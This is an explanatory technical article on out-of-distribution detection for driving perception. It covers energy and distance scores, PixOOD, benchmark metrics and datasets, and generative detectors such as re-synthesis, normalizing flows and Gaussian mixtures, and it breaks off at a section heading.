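# Combining distance-based out-of-distribution detection with generative models or ensembles in driving perception

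## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a driving system and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that fall outside the range of a neural network's training data. In a driving system, the network is often a semantic segmentation network, which assigns each pixel of a camera image to one class from a fixed list. Researchers usually take the list from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in European cities. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) gives the dataset's size as 2,975 training and 500 validation images. The Cityscapes evaluation uses 19 classes, such as road, car and bicycle. A network limited to these classes assigns one of them even to objects that fit none, such as a dog or a crate that has fallen off a lorry.

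*Fishyscapes* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues), an early benchmark for this problem, includes an example in which a standard segmentation network confidently labels a dog in the street as road. That is about the worst of the 19 possible labels for software that has to decide where the car can drive. An OOD detector adds a score for each pixel alongside the class labels, which should be high on the dog and low everywhere else.

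### From features to an alarm

A segmentation network works in stages. For each pixel or image patch it computes a *feature*, a long vector of numbers that encodes what that part of the image looks like. A final layer turns the feature into *logits*, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

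The largest $p_i$ is the softmax confidence. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divides existing OOD scores into those computed from features and those computed from outputs. With either kind, the detector flags every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.

Low softmax confidence is the simplest OOD score, and it has a built-in defect. Add 5 to every logit and the confidence stays exactly the same, because the division cancels the change. So it measures how far the winning class leads the others, and loses the information about how strongly any class responded at all. The energy score keeps that information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it with the LogSumExp function, where $T$ is a temperature that one can leave at 1:

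$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Familiar inputs tend to have large logits and therefore low energy, so a higher energy means a less familiar input. In one example, a classifier of small photographs gives a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and an unfamiliar one 0.99, which are too close to tell the images apart. Their energies are further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Confidence separates the images less well because, at $T=1$, its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit. For familiar inputs, the energy tends to be low and the largest logit tends to be high, so they partly cancel.

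With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the energy score cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 51% to 33% across six sets of unfamiliar images. None of these were driving images. *TriScore* (2026) still uses the score as a standard baseline, but points out that a trained classifier can give some classes larger logits on every input, which skews the energy. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

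### What counts as unknown

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. The input may belong to a class missing from the training data, such as a moose on the road. Every available label is then wrong, so the detector should raise an alarm. The input may also belong to a known class but appear under new conditions, such as a car in heavy snow. This is called *domain shift*, and an alarm would be a false alarm because "car" is still the right label.

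Unfamiliar objects and domain shift can both produce unusual features. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) found that domain shift typically degraded detectors built on the statistics of Cityscapes data, especially where road surfaces varied. The line between known and unknown objects is also not always sharp. A rickshaw, for example, could be treated as an odd car or as a new class. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues added a second task to their benchmark, in which the detector must find anything on the road that the car cannot drive over, whether or not it belongs to a known class.

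Detectors also differ in whether they score pixels, objects or whole frames. Most driving benchmarks use pixel-level scores, which outline the unknown object. But a tracker needs pixels grouped into objects, so *OoDIS* (2024) relabels three pixel-level test sets with separate objects and bounding boxes. A whole-frame score suits a decision such as handing control back to the driver in a strange scene, but it does not locate the unknown object.

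### Three families, and the reason for pairing them

A distance detector stores training features, or a summary such as the mean of each class, and scores a new feature by how far it lies from them. It can work on an existing network without retraining, but it may also give a high score to a known road surface under unfamiliar light.

A generative model learns how the training images or their features are distributed, and the detector flags inputs that the model assigns low probability or reconstructs poorly. Such models sometimes assign high probability to images from a different dataset, or reconstruct an unknown object fairly well.

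A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, and the score comes from their disagreement or combined uncertainty. Ordinary but ambiguous pixels can also raise the score, and networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake.

The argument for pairing a distance score with one of the other two methods is that these weaknesses have different causes. Suppose each of two detectors misses 20% of unknown objects. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss only 4% of those objects. If they miss the same objects, the second detector catches nothing new, and it adds computing time and perhaps more false alarms. The benefit therefore depends on how much the misses overlap, which has to be measured.

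### Counting pixels

Two quantities underlie most of the published scores. *Recall* is the share of OOD pixels that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged pixels that really are OOD. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision, and average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots one against the other as the threshold moves:

$$\text{AP} \approx \int \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall})$$

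An older practice is to report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of in-distribution pixels that the detector wrongly flags. On driving images, this measure makes the detector look better than it is. Images in LostAndFound, a set of real images with small obstacles on the road, have 2048 by 1024 pixels, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the pixels in an image produces about 21,000 false positives. Chan and colleagues report that obstacles cover 0.12% of a LostAndFound image, or about 2,500 pixels. If the detector catches 95% of those, only one flagged pixel in ten lies on an obstacle. Yet a ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 94%, because neither of its axes depends on how rare the obstacles are. AP is based on precision, which falls as obstacles become rarer, so AP falls too.

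Measured results show the same gap between ROC area and AP. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, tested several detectors on simulated street scenes, and the best one reached a ROC area of 89.3% but an AP of 10.6%. They computed each metric per image and then averaged, whereas Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, pool the pixels of the whole test set first. The two procedures weight images differently, so AP values from different papers may not be comparable.

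AP summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use in a car. FPR95 is measured at one strict threshold, set just low enough for the detector to catch 95% of OOD pixels, and is the share of in-distribution pixels that it flags by mistake. Liu and colleagues treat in-distribution images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector misses, the reverse of the driving convention.

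Neither metric gives a small object its due, because a nearby sofa has many more pixels than a distant brick. Component-level F1 counts connected regions instead. For a true region $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all predicted regions that touch it, and $A(k)$ the pixels of the other true regions. Chan and colleagues compute an adjusted overlap:

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

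Removing $A(k)$ means that one predicted blob over two neighbouring obstacles does not count as an error. The region is a true positive (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a cut-off $\tau$, and otherwise a false negative (FN). A predicted region is a false positive (FP) if the share of its pixels on true objects is $\tau$ or less. Then

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

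and the benchmark averages this over eleven cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75. Say an obstacle has 100 pixels and the prediction covers 80 of them plus 40 pixels of bare road. The sIoU is 80/140, or 0.57, so the obstacle counts as found at the seven lower cut-offs and as missed at the four higher ones.

### The main test sets

SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, and an obstacle track, RoadObstacle21. LostAndFound-NoKnown omits the LostAndFound images in which children or bicycles count as unknown, since both occur in Cityscapes. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) describes the contents of the older RoadAnomaly dataset and the large gap between it and Cityscapes.

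| Test set | Test images | Unknown content | Distance from Cityscapes | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 types, anywhere in the image | Large: web images from around the world | Chan and colleagues |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 types, on the road only | Large: varied road surfaces, snow, night | Chan and colleagues |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 7 types, small, on the road | Small: same camera set-up, Germany, clear weather | Chan and colleagues |
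| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275, plus 100 for validation | Real road hazards, mostly very small | Small: same camera set-up, but side streets and car parks | Blum and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000, plus 30 for validation | Objects pasted in from another dataset | Very small: Cityscapes images, some with artificial fog | Blum and colleagues |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | Animals, rocks and similar | Large: web images | *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* |
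| StreetHazards | 1,500 | 250 object models | Not comparable: simulated, with its own 12 training classes | Hendrycks and colleagues |

The same AP can reflect different performance on different rows, because a detector that scores pixels at random has an AP roughly equal to the share of OOD pixels among the evaluated pixels. Based on figures from Chan and colleagues, that share is about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. The sets also overlap. RoadAnomaly21 extends RoadAnomaly, and two of the others come from LostAndFound, so good results on both sets in either pair are weaker evidence than good results on two unrelated sets.

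### Training with stand-in unknowns

Some detectors have practised on unknown objects before the test. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the training objective, computed on an auxiliary set of outliers $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathcal{L}_{OE}(f(x'))\big]$$

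For an ordinary classifier, $\mathcal{L}_{OE}$ penalises predictions on outliers that deviate from equal probability for all classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. In driving work, the outliers are typically objects cut from a general photo collection such as COCO and pasted into street scenes.

With one network on LostAndFound-NoKnown, Shoeb and colleagues measured an AP of 37% for softmax entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes) and 85% after training with outliers, known as outlier exposure. Segmentation accuracy on the known classes fell by about two percentage points. They question how far the gain extends to objects unlike the training outliers, and whether an object is still out-of-distribution once the network has trained on similar ones. They leave Fishyscapes Static out of their survey because pasting objects into images, as that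 dataset does, is too close to the training procedure. A comparison between a detector with outlier exposure and one without it mostly measures the effect of the exposure.

### What the test sets leave out

RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown score only the road area. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) argues that such masks hide false alarms on buildings, sky and vegetation. It applies this criticism to all the standard benchmarks, which is too broad because RoadAnomaly21 scores nearly the full image. On LostAndFound, ordinary pixels inside the mask make up only 15% of the image. If the earlier calculation is repeated with a 1% error rate on those pixels alone, precision rises from 10% to about 43% with no improvement in the detector. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* scores full LostAndFound frames instead, although Blum and colleagues found that the original labels covered only the obstacles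 and a coarse outline of the road.

For component scores, SegmentMeIfYouCan by default discards predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 pixels on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues based these thresholds on the smallest ground-truth regions, and entrants may submit their own masks instead. With the default procedure, a detector gets no credit for finding only a corner of a small obstacle and no penalty for scattering tiny false alarms over the road.

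The choice of threshold is a more serious problem for anyone building a system. The default is to pick the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels, which a car does not have. Shoeb and colleagues point out that this hides how some detectors' performance collapses when the threshold moves slightly. FPR95 also depends on labels, since finding the 95% point requires knowing which pixels are OOD.

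*AD4AD* (2026) notes that both SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets contain only images with anomalies, so they cannot show how often a detector would raise a false alarm on an ordinary road with no anomalies. Chan and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety guarantee.

Newer test sets address some of this. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, which has varied weather and more complicated scenes. According to *ClimaOoD* (2025), which uses synthetic images to build a larger set, ComsAmy has 468 images, too few for a robust evaluation. Other test sets include 3D or multi-sensor data. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists a 3D set called Spotting the Unexpected, and *DriveOSS* (2026) provides 52 real scenes recorded with several sensors in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night conditions. *DriveOSS* has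 its own training scenes, which contain only known classes, and keeps the scenes with unknown objects for validation and testing. A detector tuned to Cityscapes camera images would therefore have to be tuned from scratch for *DriveOSS*.

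## Building the distance score

Building a distance detector takes four steps:

1. Choose a network and a layer. The network can be the car's own segmentation network or a separate one. Early layers keep fine detail but respond mostly to edges and texture, while late layers describe content more coarsely.
2. Run the training images through the network, and keep either a sample of the features or a summary of each class.
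3. Compute the distance from each feature of a new image to whatever was kept.
4. Enlarge the resulting grid of distances to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a score.

The grid in step 4 can be very coarse. A vision transformer is a network that cuts the image into square patches and computes one feature for each, taking the other patches into account. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 1280 by 720 pixels has only 80 by 45 features. Interpolating between them gives a smooth map but cannot restore the lost detail.

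### Two ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its mean and its spread. If class $c$ has $N_c$ training features $z_i$, then

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

and the distance of a new feature $z$ from the class is

$$M_c(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (z-\mu_c)}$$

The score can be the smallest $M_c$ over all classes or the distance to the class the network predicted. If the network labels a pavement pixel as road, for example, the pixel's feature may lie close to the pavement class but far from the road class, so the smallest distance is low while the distance to the predicted class is high. Distance to the predicted class therefore also detects some ordinary misclassifications.

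The matrix $\Sigma_c^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the class varies a lot. For example, if a class has its mean at the origin and a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the point (4, 0) is 4 units from the mean in Euclidean distance, and (2, 2) is only 2.83. Their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$ and $\sqrt{4/4 + 4/1} \approx 2.24$, so the order reverses. This happens because points in the class often lie 2 units from the mean along the first axis but rarely that far along the second.

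A single mean and covariance matrix describe one cluster of points, but the features of a real class often form several. Suppose the features of a class form two tight, equally large clusters at −3 and +3 on a line. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is about 3. A new point at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, although no training feature lies near it. The training features have distances of about 1, so the new point is rated as more typical of the class than they are.

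The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this mistake because it compares the new feature with individual stored features $r_i$:

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(z)} \lVert z - r_i \rVert$$

Here $N_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ stored features closest to $z$. The point at 0 now scores about 3, and points inside either cluster score close to 0. However, the detector has to store many features and search through them each time it scores a patch. A compromise is to keep a few hundred representative features per class, known as prototypes.

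### Rejecting pixels by Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues introduced the class-by-class Mahalanobis score in 2018 for whole images. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied it to single pixels to see whether it could remove a segmentation network's mistakes. They tested PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabv3+, one built on the large ResNet101 and one on the small MobileNetV2, all trained on Cityscapes. For each class, they computed the mean and covariance from up to a million correctly classified training pixels, then scored each new pixel by its distance to the predicted class.

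Their vectors were the 19 softmax probabilities rather than hidden features, so the score, like softmax confidence, does not reflect how strongly any class responded. Because the 19 probabilities always add up to one, their covariance matrix has no inverse, and anyone repeating the method needs a pseudo-inverse or a small constant added to the diagonal.

The experiment measures the trade-off between risk and coverage. Risk is one minus the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that remain after the detector has rejected the most distant ones. Henriksson and colleagues gave an example safety requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. The table gives each network's coverage at 15% risk.

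| Test set | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+, MobileNetV2 | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.19% | 98.18% | 98.67% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 86.19% | 46.36% | 93.48% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.66% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

On Cityscapes the risk was 18% to 20% before any rejection, so rejecting 1% to 2% of pixels was enough to meet the requirement. On KITTI-360 the risk started at 25% to 29%, and two of the three networks still met the requirement. On BDD100K no network came close. The best one started at a risk of about 43% and still had a risk of 29% after rejecting half its pixels.

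On BDD100K there were more errors to remove, and the distance was also worse at detecting them. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.88 or 0.89 on Cityscapes validation images to between 0.54 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. On several datasets, a stricter threshold raised PSPNet's risk because the detector was discarding correct pixels.

These figures are a best case because Henriksson and colleagues spread 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each image, which they acknowledge is not feasible in a running system. Some of the measured risk may also come from differences in labels and camera angles, because A2D2 divides certain classes more finely than Cityscapes does and not all BDD100K images were taken facing straight ahead. Every scored pixel belonged to a known class, so the experiment shows how well the distance finds misclassified pixels under domain shift but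 gives little evidence of how well it finds objects from unknown classes, such as a moose.

### Which features to store

Blum and colleagues tried a nearest-neighbour score on Fishyscapes, and it did worse than most of the other methods. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, attributed much of this poor performance to the features. They trained segmentation networks with four different encoders (the part of the network that computes the features), stored 100,000 training features for each and used $k = 3$. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T are convolutional networks, which compute features by applying small filters across the image. MiT-B2 and ViT-S are transformers, although MiT-B2 also contains convolutional layers. None of the networks was trained on stand-in unknown objects.

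| Encoder | RoadAnomaly AP, distance | RoadAnomaly AP, energy | RoadAnomaly FPR95, distance | StreetHazards AP, distance | StreetHazards AP, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 27.8% | 28.6% | 54.7% | 15.3% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 40.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.3% | 15.8% |
| MiT-B2 | 72.6% | 69.6% | 18.4% | 37.3% | 16.1% |
| ViT-S | 79.5% | 56.4% | 19.8% | 45.7% | 18.2% |

The same distance rule has an AP of 28% with one encoder and 79% with another. With ResNet50, it is no better than the energy score, which takes almost no compute. The ranking of encoders by AP also does not follow their accuracy on the known classes, where ConvNeXt-T had a mean IoU of 81% on Cityscapes and ViT-S had 72%. A team that picks its encoder by segmentation accuracy alone could get poor features for a distance score.

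Performance also depends on which layer the features come from. In both convolutional encoders, the third of four stages worked best. Transformers offer a further choice because their attention mechanism computes three vectors for each patch, called the query, the key and the value. The network compares a patch's query with the keys of other patches to decide how much of their values to mix in. On RoadAnomaly, a larger transformer, ViT-B, reached an AP of 85.4% with keys, 78.1% with queries, 77.7% with values and 71.6% with the layer's ordinary output. MiT-B2 reached 79.4% with queries, 76.0% with keys and only 48.6% with the layer's output. Vectors from inside the attention mechanism therefore worked better than the layer's output in both networks, but the evidence for choosing keys in particular is weak. Galesso and colleagues chose them partly because earlier work had. They suspect that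 attention helps because it already compares features for similarity, but concede that this is hard to prove.

The remaining settings had smaller effects:

- **Number of neighbours.** Performance declined when $k$ rose above 3. Averaging over three neighbours also makes the score less dependent on one odd stored feature.
- **Number of stored features.** AP was still rising at one million, and 100,000 is a compromise with search time. With 16-pixel patches at full resolution, the Cityscapes training set has about 24 million patches, so 100,000 is around 0.4% of them.
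- **Choice of stored features.** Random sampling did about as well as selection methods that try to cover the whole feature space, provided the sample was large enough.
- **Type of distance.** Euclidean distance reached an AP of 85.8% with ViT-B. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, reached 80.7%.

Galesso and colleagues compared these settings on RoadAnomaly and StreetHazards, which they also used as test sets, so the best figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

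Their most informative experiment varied the number of feature groups. A transformer divides each feature vector among several attention heads, and each head computes its part separately. Galesso and colleagues retrained ViT-S with different numbers of heads while keeping the vector at 384 numbers. The AP on RoadAnomaly was 45% with one head and 80% with the usual six. Segmentation accuracy also rose, from 63% to 71%, so the higher AP may just reflect a better network overall. For ConvNeXt-T, they split the convolutions into groups to imitate the heads. Going from one group to three raised the AP from 31% to 44% while segmentation accuracy fell from 76% to 75%, so a better network overall doesn't explain that gain. With six groups, the AP fell to 34%.

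Detection performance also varied greatly from one pass through the encoder's training data to the next, and it tended to peak before segmentation accuracy stopped improving. Galesso and colleagues nevertheless kept the versions that segmented best. Choosing the version that detects best would require labelled examples of unknown objects, so the detector would no longer be developed without such examples.

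### Features from foundation models

The encoders in these comparisons finished their training on the 19 Cityscapes classes or the 12 StreetHazards classes. An alternative is to take features from an unmodified foundation model, a network trained on a large and varied collection of images. DINOv2 is one such model, trained by self-supervision (without human labels).

This does not obviously help. When Galesso and colleagues replaced their ViT-B features with features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, AP on RoadAnomaly dropped from about 85% to 68%, which was still well above the scores of both convolutional encoders. But Shoeb and colleagues describe a detector, UEM, that modelled unknown objects better with DINOv2 features than with those from a fully supervised transformer. UEM trains with outliers and does not rely on distance, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

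The most developed driving detector of this kind is PixOOD. In *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025), an extended version of a 2024 conference paper, each class has up to 1,000 prototypes in the 1,024-dimensional feature space of a frozen DINOv2 model. The distance of a patch feature $x$ to class $i$ is the distance to the nearest prototype of that class:

$$d^{\,i}(x) = \min_k \lVert x - c^{\,i}_k \rVert$$

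The prototypes come from a relative of k-means clustering. Each training feature $x_n$ has a share $w_{nk}$ in each prototype $c_k$, larger for closer prototypes, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{k} w_{nk}\left(\frac{\lVert x_n - c_k\rVert}{\beta_k} + \log \beta_k\right)$$

The scale $\beta_k$ lets a prototype in a sparse region cover a wider area, and the logarithm keeps the scale from growing without limit. A feature's shares start out spread over many prototypes and concentrate almost entirely on one as training goes on. When a prototype attracts too few features, the algorithm moves it to a randomly chosen training feature. Because the distances are not squared, outliers affect the prototypes less than in ordinary k-means.

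PixOOD combines this distance with a logit for each class, which a small classifier computes from the same features. The detector treats the distance and logit as the two coordinates of a point. It fits a normal distribution to the points from the training data, assumes a very broad one for unknown inputs, and takes the ratio of the two densities. It then converts this ratio into a score for which a threshold of 0.95 flags 5% of the in-distribution training patches.

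Averaged over three test sets and scored on the road only, the distance alone had an AP of 81.1%, the classifier's softmax confidence 73.9% and the full detector 94.8%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the pairing from that of the fitted decision rule, so the gain can only be attributed to the two together. The same tests support the two-cluster example. A car's wheels and windscreen look very different, so an average of their features describes neither. The full detector's AP rose from 88.1% with a single mean per class to 94.1% with 200 prototypes and 94.8% with 1,000.

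A user of PixOOD also has to choose which classes count as familiar. When only road and pavement did, it scored 94.8% on the road area but 25.8% over whole images, because it also flagged cars and buildings. A version that treats all classes jointly scored 87.1% on the road area and 76.8% over whole images.

PixOOD has the highest AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, at 85.1%. However, the survey omits the detector NFlowJS, for which Vojíř and colleagues, who developed PixOOD, list 89.3%. PixOOD's component-level F1 is also only 44%, below several detectors with a lower AP. It finds most of the right pixels but does not outline objects cleanly. Vojíř and colleagues list holes in large objects and regions marked too small or too large among its typical errors.

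Foundation-model features can also be used to judge whole frames. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared four such models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, using Cityscapes as the training data. Their simplest score is the average cosine similarity between a new frame and all training frames. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar frames and counted how many unfamiliar ones passed. On LostAndFound, 30% passed with the largest DINOv2 model and 24% with the best version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. With a nearest-neighbour score on features from a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network, 78% passed.

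It is less clear what these scores measure. LostAndFound differs from Cityscapes in its streets and car parks as well as its obstacles. When the unfamiliar frames were Cityscapes images with artificial objects painted in, 73% passed as familiar with the same DINOv2 model and 54% with CLIP. Part of the success on LostAndFound may therefore have come from detecting a different location, although the artificial objects may also be harder to detect for other reasons.

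DINOv2 was also among the models least sensitive to weather. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the training features by several Gaussian clouds instead of one, accepted 84% of frames with heavy artificial fog as familiar when it used one version of DINOv2, but only 10% when it used one version of Grounding DINO, an object detection model. This insensitivity is a serious weakness in a monitor that should warn about fog. It could be an advantage in a detector that should find strange objects and ignore the weather, but whole-frame results don't show that. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) found that the best methods for pixels were not necessarily the best ones for whole images.

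*DINOv3* (2025) reports strong results with the successor model as a base for segmentation and object detection. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) builds a detector for industrial defects on frozen features from a small DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters. Factory images show similar objects under similar conditions, so good results on them are only weak evidence that the approach would work on street scenes.

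### Why distance scores fail

Patch-based distances can miss small obstacles. PixOOD shrinks a LostAndFound image from 2,048 to 1,792 pixels in width and cuts it into 14-pixel patches, so each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original. An obstacle covering 50 pixels fills a fifth of one patch, and the feature mostly reflects the asphalt around it. Lowering the threshold to catch such an obstacle causes false alarms at kerbs and other class borders, where patches also have mixed contents. Vojíř and colleagues reduce the problem by interpolating the features before computing the distances, which raised the AP from 92.1% to 94.8%, but the failures they show still include small objects. Galesso and colleagues report the same limitation. Even combined with the energy score, their distance reached an AP of 72.7% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 81.5% for DaCUP, a detector designed for road obstacles.

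High-dimensional features also make distances harder to tell apart. If the coordinates of two random points are independent and normally distributed, the squared distance between them varies by about $\sqrt{2/D}$ of its average, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. This is 100% for $D = 2$ but only 4% for $D = 1024$, where all points are almost equally far apart and the nearest is barely closer than the rest. Real features are clustered and correlated, which weakens the effect, and Galesso and colleagues found that their distances still separated known from unknown pixels. Shrinking the feature vector improved the results for ConvNeXt-T but not for ViT-S, so a large $D$ is not harmful in itself.

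The Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive to estimation error because it needs the whole covariance matrix. With 1,024 dimensions, each class's matrix has 524,800 separate numbers to estimate, and inverting it magnifies errors in the directions with the least variance. If the true variance in one direction is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0025, every deviation in that direction counts twice as much as it should. The problem is worst for rare classes, which have the fewest independent examples. Sharing one covariance matrix between classes, or reducing the dimension first, makes the estimate more stable but describes the classes less precisely.

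Domain shift produces false alarms because a distance score measures only resemblance to the training images, and a familiar kind of object can look quite unlike them. PixOOD flagged mountains, which do not appear in Cityscapes, and a convertible that one could see through. Such warnings count as errors on the benchmark, but Vojíř and colleagues point out that some users may want them.

How much a detector's accuracy drops in a new environment depends on what it has to recognise. Vojíř and colleagues tested PixOOD on ISSU, a set of Indian street scenes, after training it either on Indian images or on Cityscapes. On the road area, its AP was 93.1% with Indian training images and 92.3% with Cityscapes. RbA, a detector without prototypes or stored features, fell from 92.7% to 62.4% in the same comparison. Over whole images, the version of PixOOD that covers all classes fell from 50.5% to 26.6%.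 Apparently, DINOv2's features for asphalt are similar in Indian and German images, but its features for the rest of the street differ.

The hardest failure to repair occurs when an unknown object has the same features as a known one. Segmentation training optimizes a network to separate its listed classes, so the network may discard differences that don't help with that. If the patches on an animal's flank end up with the features of a bush, their distance to the training data is small under any formula. This is mainly an argument, since none of these experiments measures how often it happens on the road. The large differences between encoders are consistent with it, but DINO's lower AP in the tests by Galesso and colleagues is a reason not to blame supervised training alone. PixOOD has a related problem on industrial images, where it misses two swapped cables because each patch looks normal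 and only the arrangement is wrong. Storing more training features would not help in either case, because the features being compared lack the information needed to detect the anomaly.

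## Adding a generative model

A distance score can miss an unknown object whose features resemble those of a known class. A second detector built on a generative model may find the object if that detector uses information the features lack. Some generative detectors generate an image from the predicted labels and compare it with the camera image. Others estimate the density of training features around a new feature, or measure how well a diffusion model removes noise from it. These last two types usually use the same kind of features as the distance score, so what they add is less clear.

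### Repainting the scene

Image re-synthesis takes three steps:

1. The segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. A generator trained on street scenes and their label maps paints a new image from the labels alone.
3. A comparison network marks the places where the painted image and the camera image disagree.

If the segmentation network labels a dog as road, the generator fills that area with asphalt, so the generated image differs from the original where the dog is.

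Comparing the two images is difficult because a label map does not determine the colour or model of a car, so the images differ even where every label is right. The comparison network has to ignore such differences and respond only where the kind of object differs. Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues point out in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) that the network needs stand-in anomalies to learn this, because the usual generators do not supply a probability that could serve as a score.

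*DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) describes re-synthesis as risky and suitable only for uniform backgrounds such as roads. The detector JSRNet works within that limit by learning to reconstruct only the road's appearance. It gives a high anomaly score to anything on the road that it reconstructs badly. Reconstruction can also fail when the model rebuilds an unknown object so well that no difference from the input remains.

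Detection can also get worse with distance from the camera. Grcić and colleagues tested SynBoost, a detector that adds uncertainty estimates to re-synthesis, on LostAndFound. Its AP fell from 93.7% for obstacles 5 to 10 metres away to 53.3% at 45 to 50 metres. Over the same range, the AP of a score based on the largest logit fell only from 76.1% to 73.9%. SynBoost has several inputs, so the experiment does not prove that re-synthesis caused the drop, but a generator can easily lose an object that covers only a few pixels.

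### Fitting a density to the features

A normalizing flow is a network $f$ that one can run backwards. Training adjusts it until it maps the training data to a standard normal distribution. The density of an input then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of the mapped point under the normal distribution. The second corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. For example, if $f$ doubles a one-dimensional input, the original data are half as spread out as the mapped data and therefore twice as dense, so the formula adds $\log 2$.

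The determinant is normally slow to compute for large inputs. A common solution is the coupling layer, which copies half of the vector and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. To reverse the layer, one recomputes the scale and shift from the copied half and undoes them. The log-determinant is just the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

Shoeb and colleagues describe two driving detectors of this kind. One, from the Fishyscapes project, fits a flow to intermediate features of a DeepLabv3+ network. The other, FlowEneDet, attaches a flow-based network to any segmentation network and trains it with correctly classified pixels as positive examples and misclassified pixels as negative examples.

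A Gaussian mixture is a simpler density. For each class $c$, with weights $\pi_{cm}$ for the Gaussian clouds, it is

$$p(z \mid c) = \sum_m \pi_{cm}\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{cm}, \Sigma_{cm})$$

GMMSeg is a segmentation network that uses Gaussian mixtures as its classifier, so the same densities provide both the label and an OOD score. Galesso and colleagues list its average precision as 57.7% on RoadAnomaly and 50.0% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

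With only one Gaussian per class, the density contains almost nothing that the Mahalanobis distance does not:

$$-2\log \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c) = M_c(z)^2 + \log\det\Sigma_c + D\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are constant within a class, so both scores rank the features of that class identically. Fitting several Gaussians to a class can change the ranking. In the earlier example of a class with two tight clusters at −3 and +3, the Mahalanobis distance rated an empty point at 0 as perfectly typical. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5, a mixture of two Gaussians gives that point a log-density about 17 lower than that of a cluster centre.

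### Why high likelihood does not mean familiar

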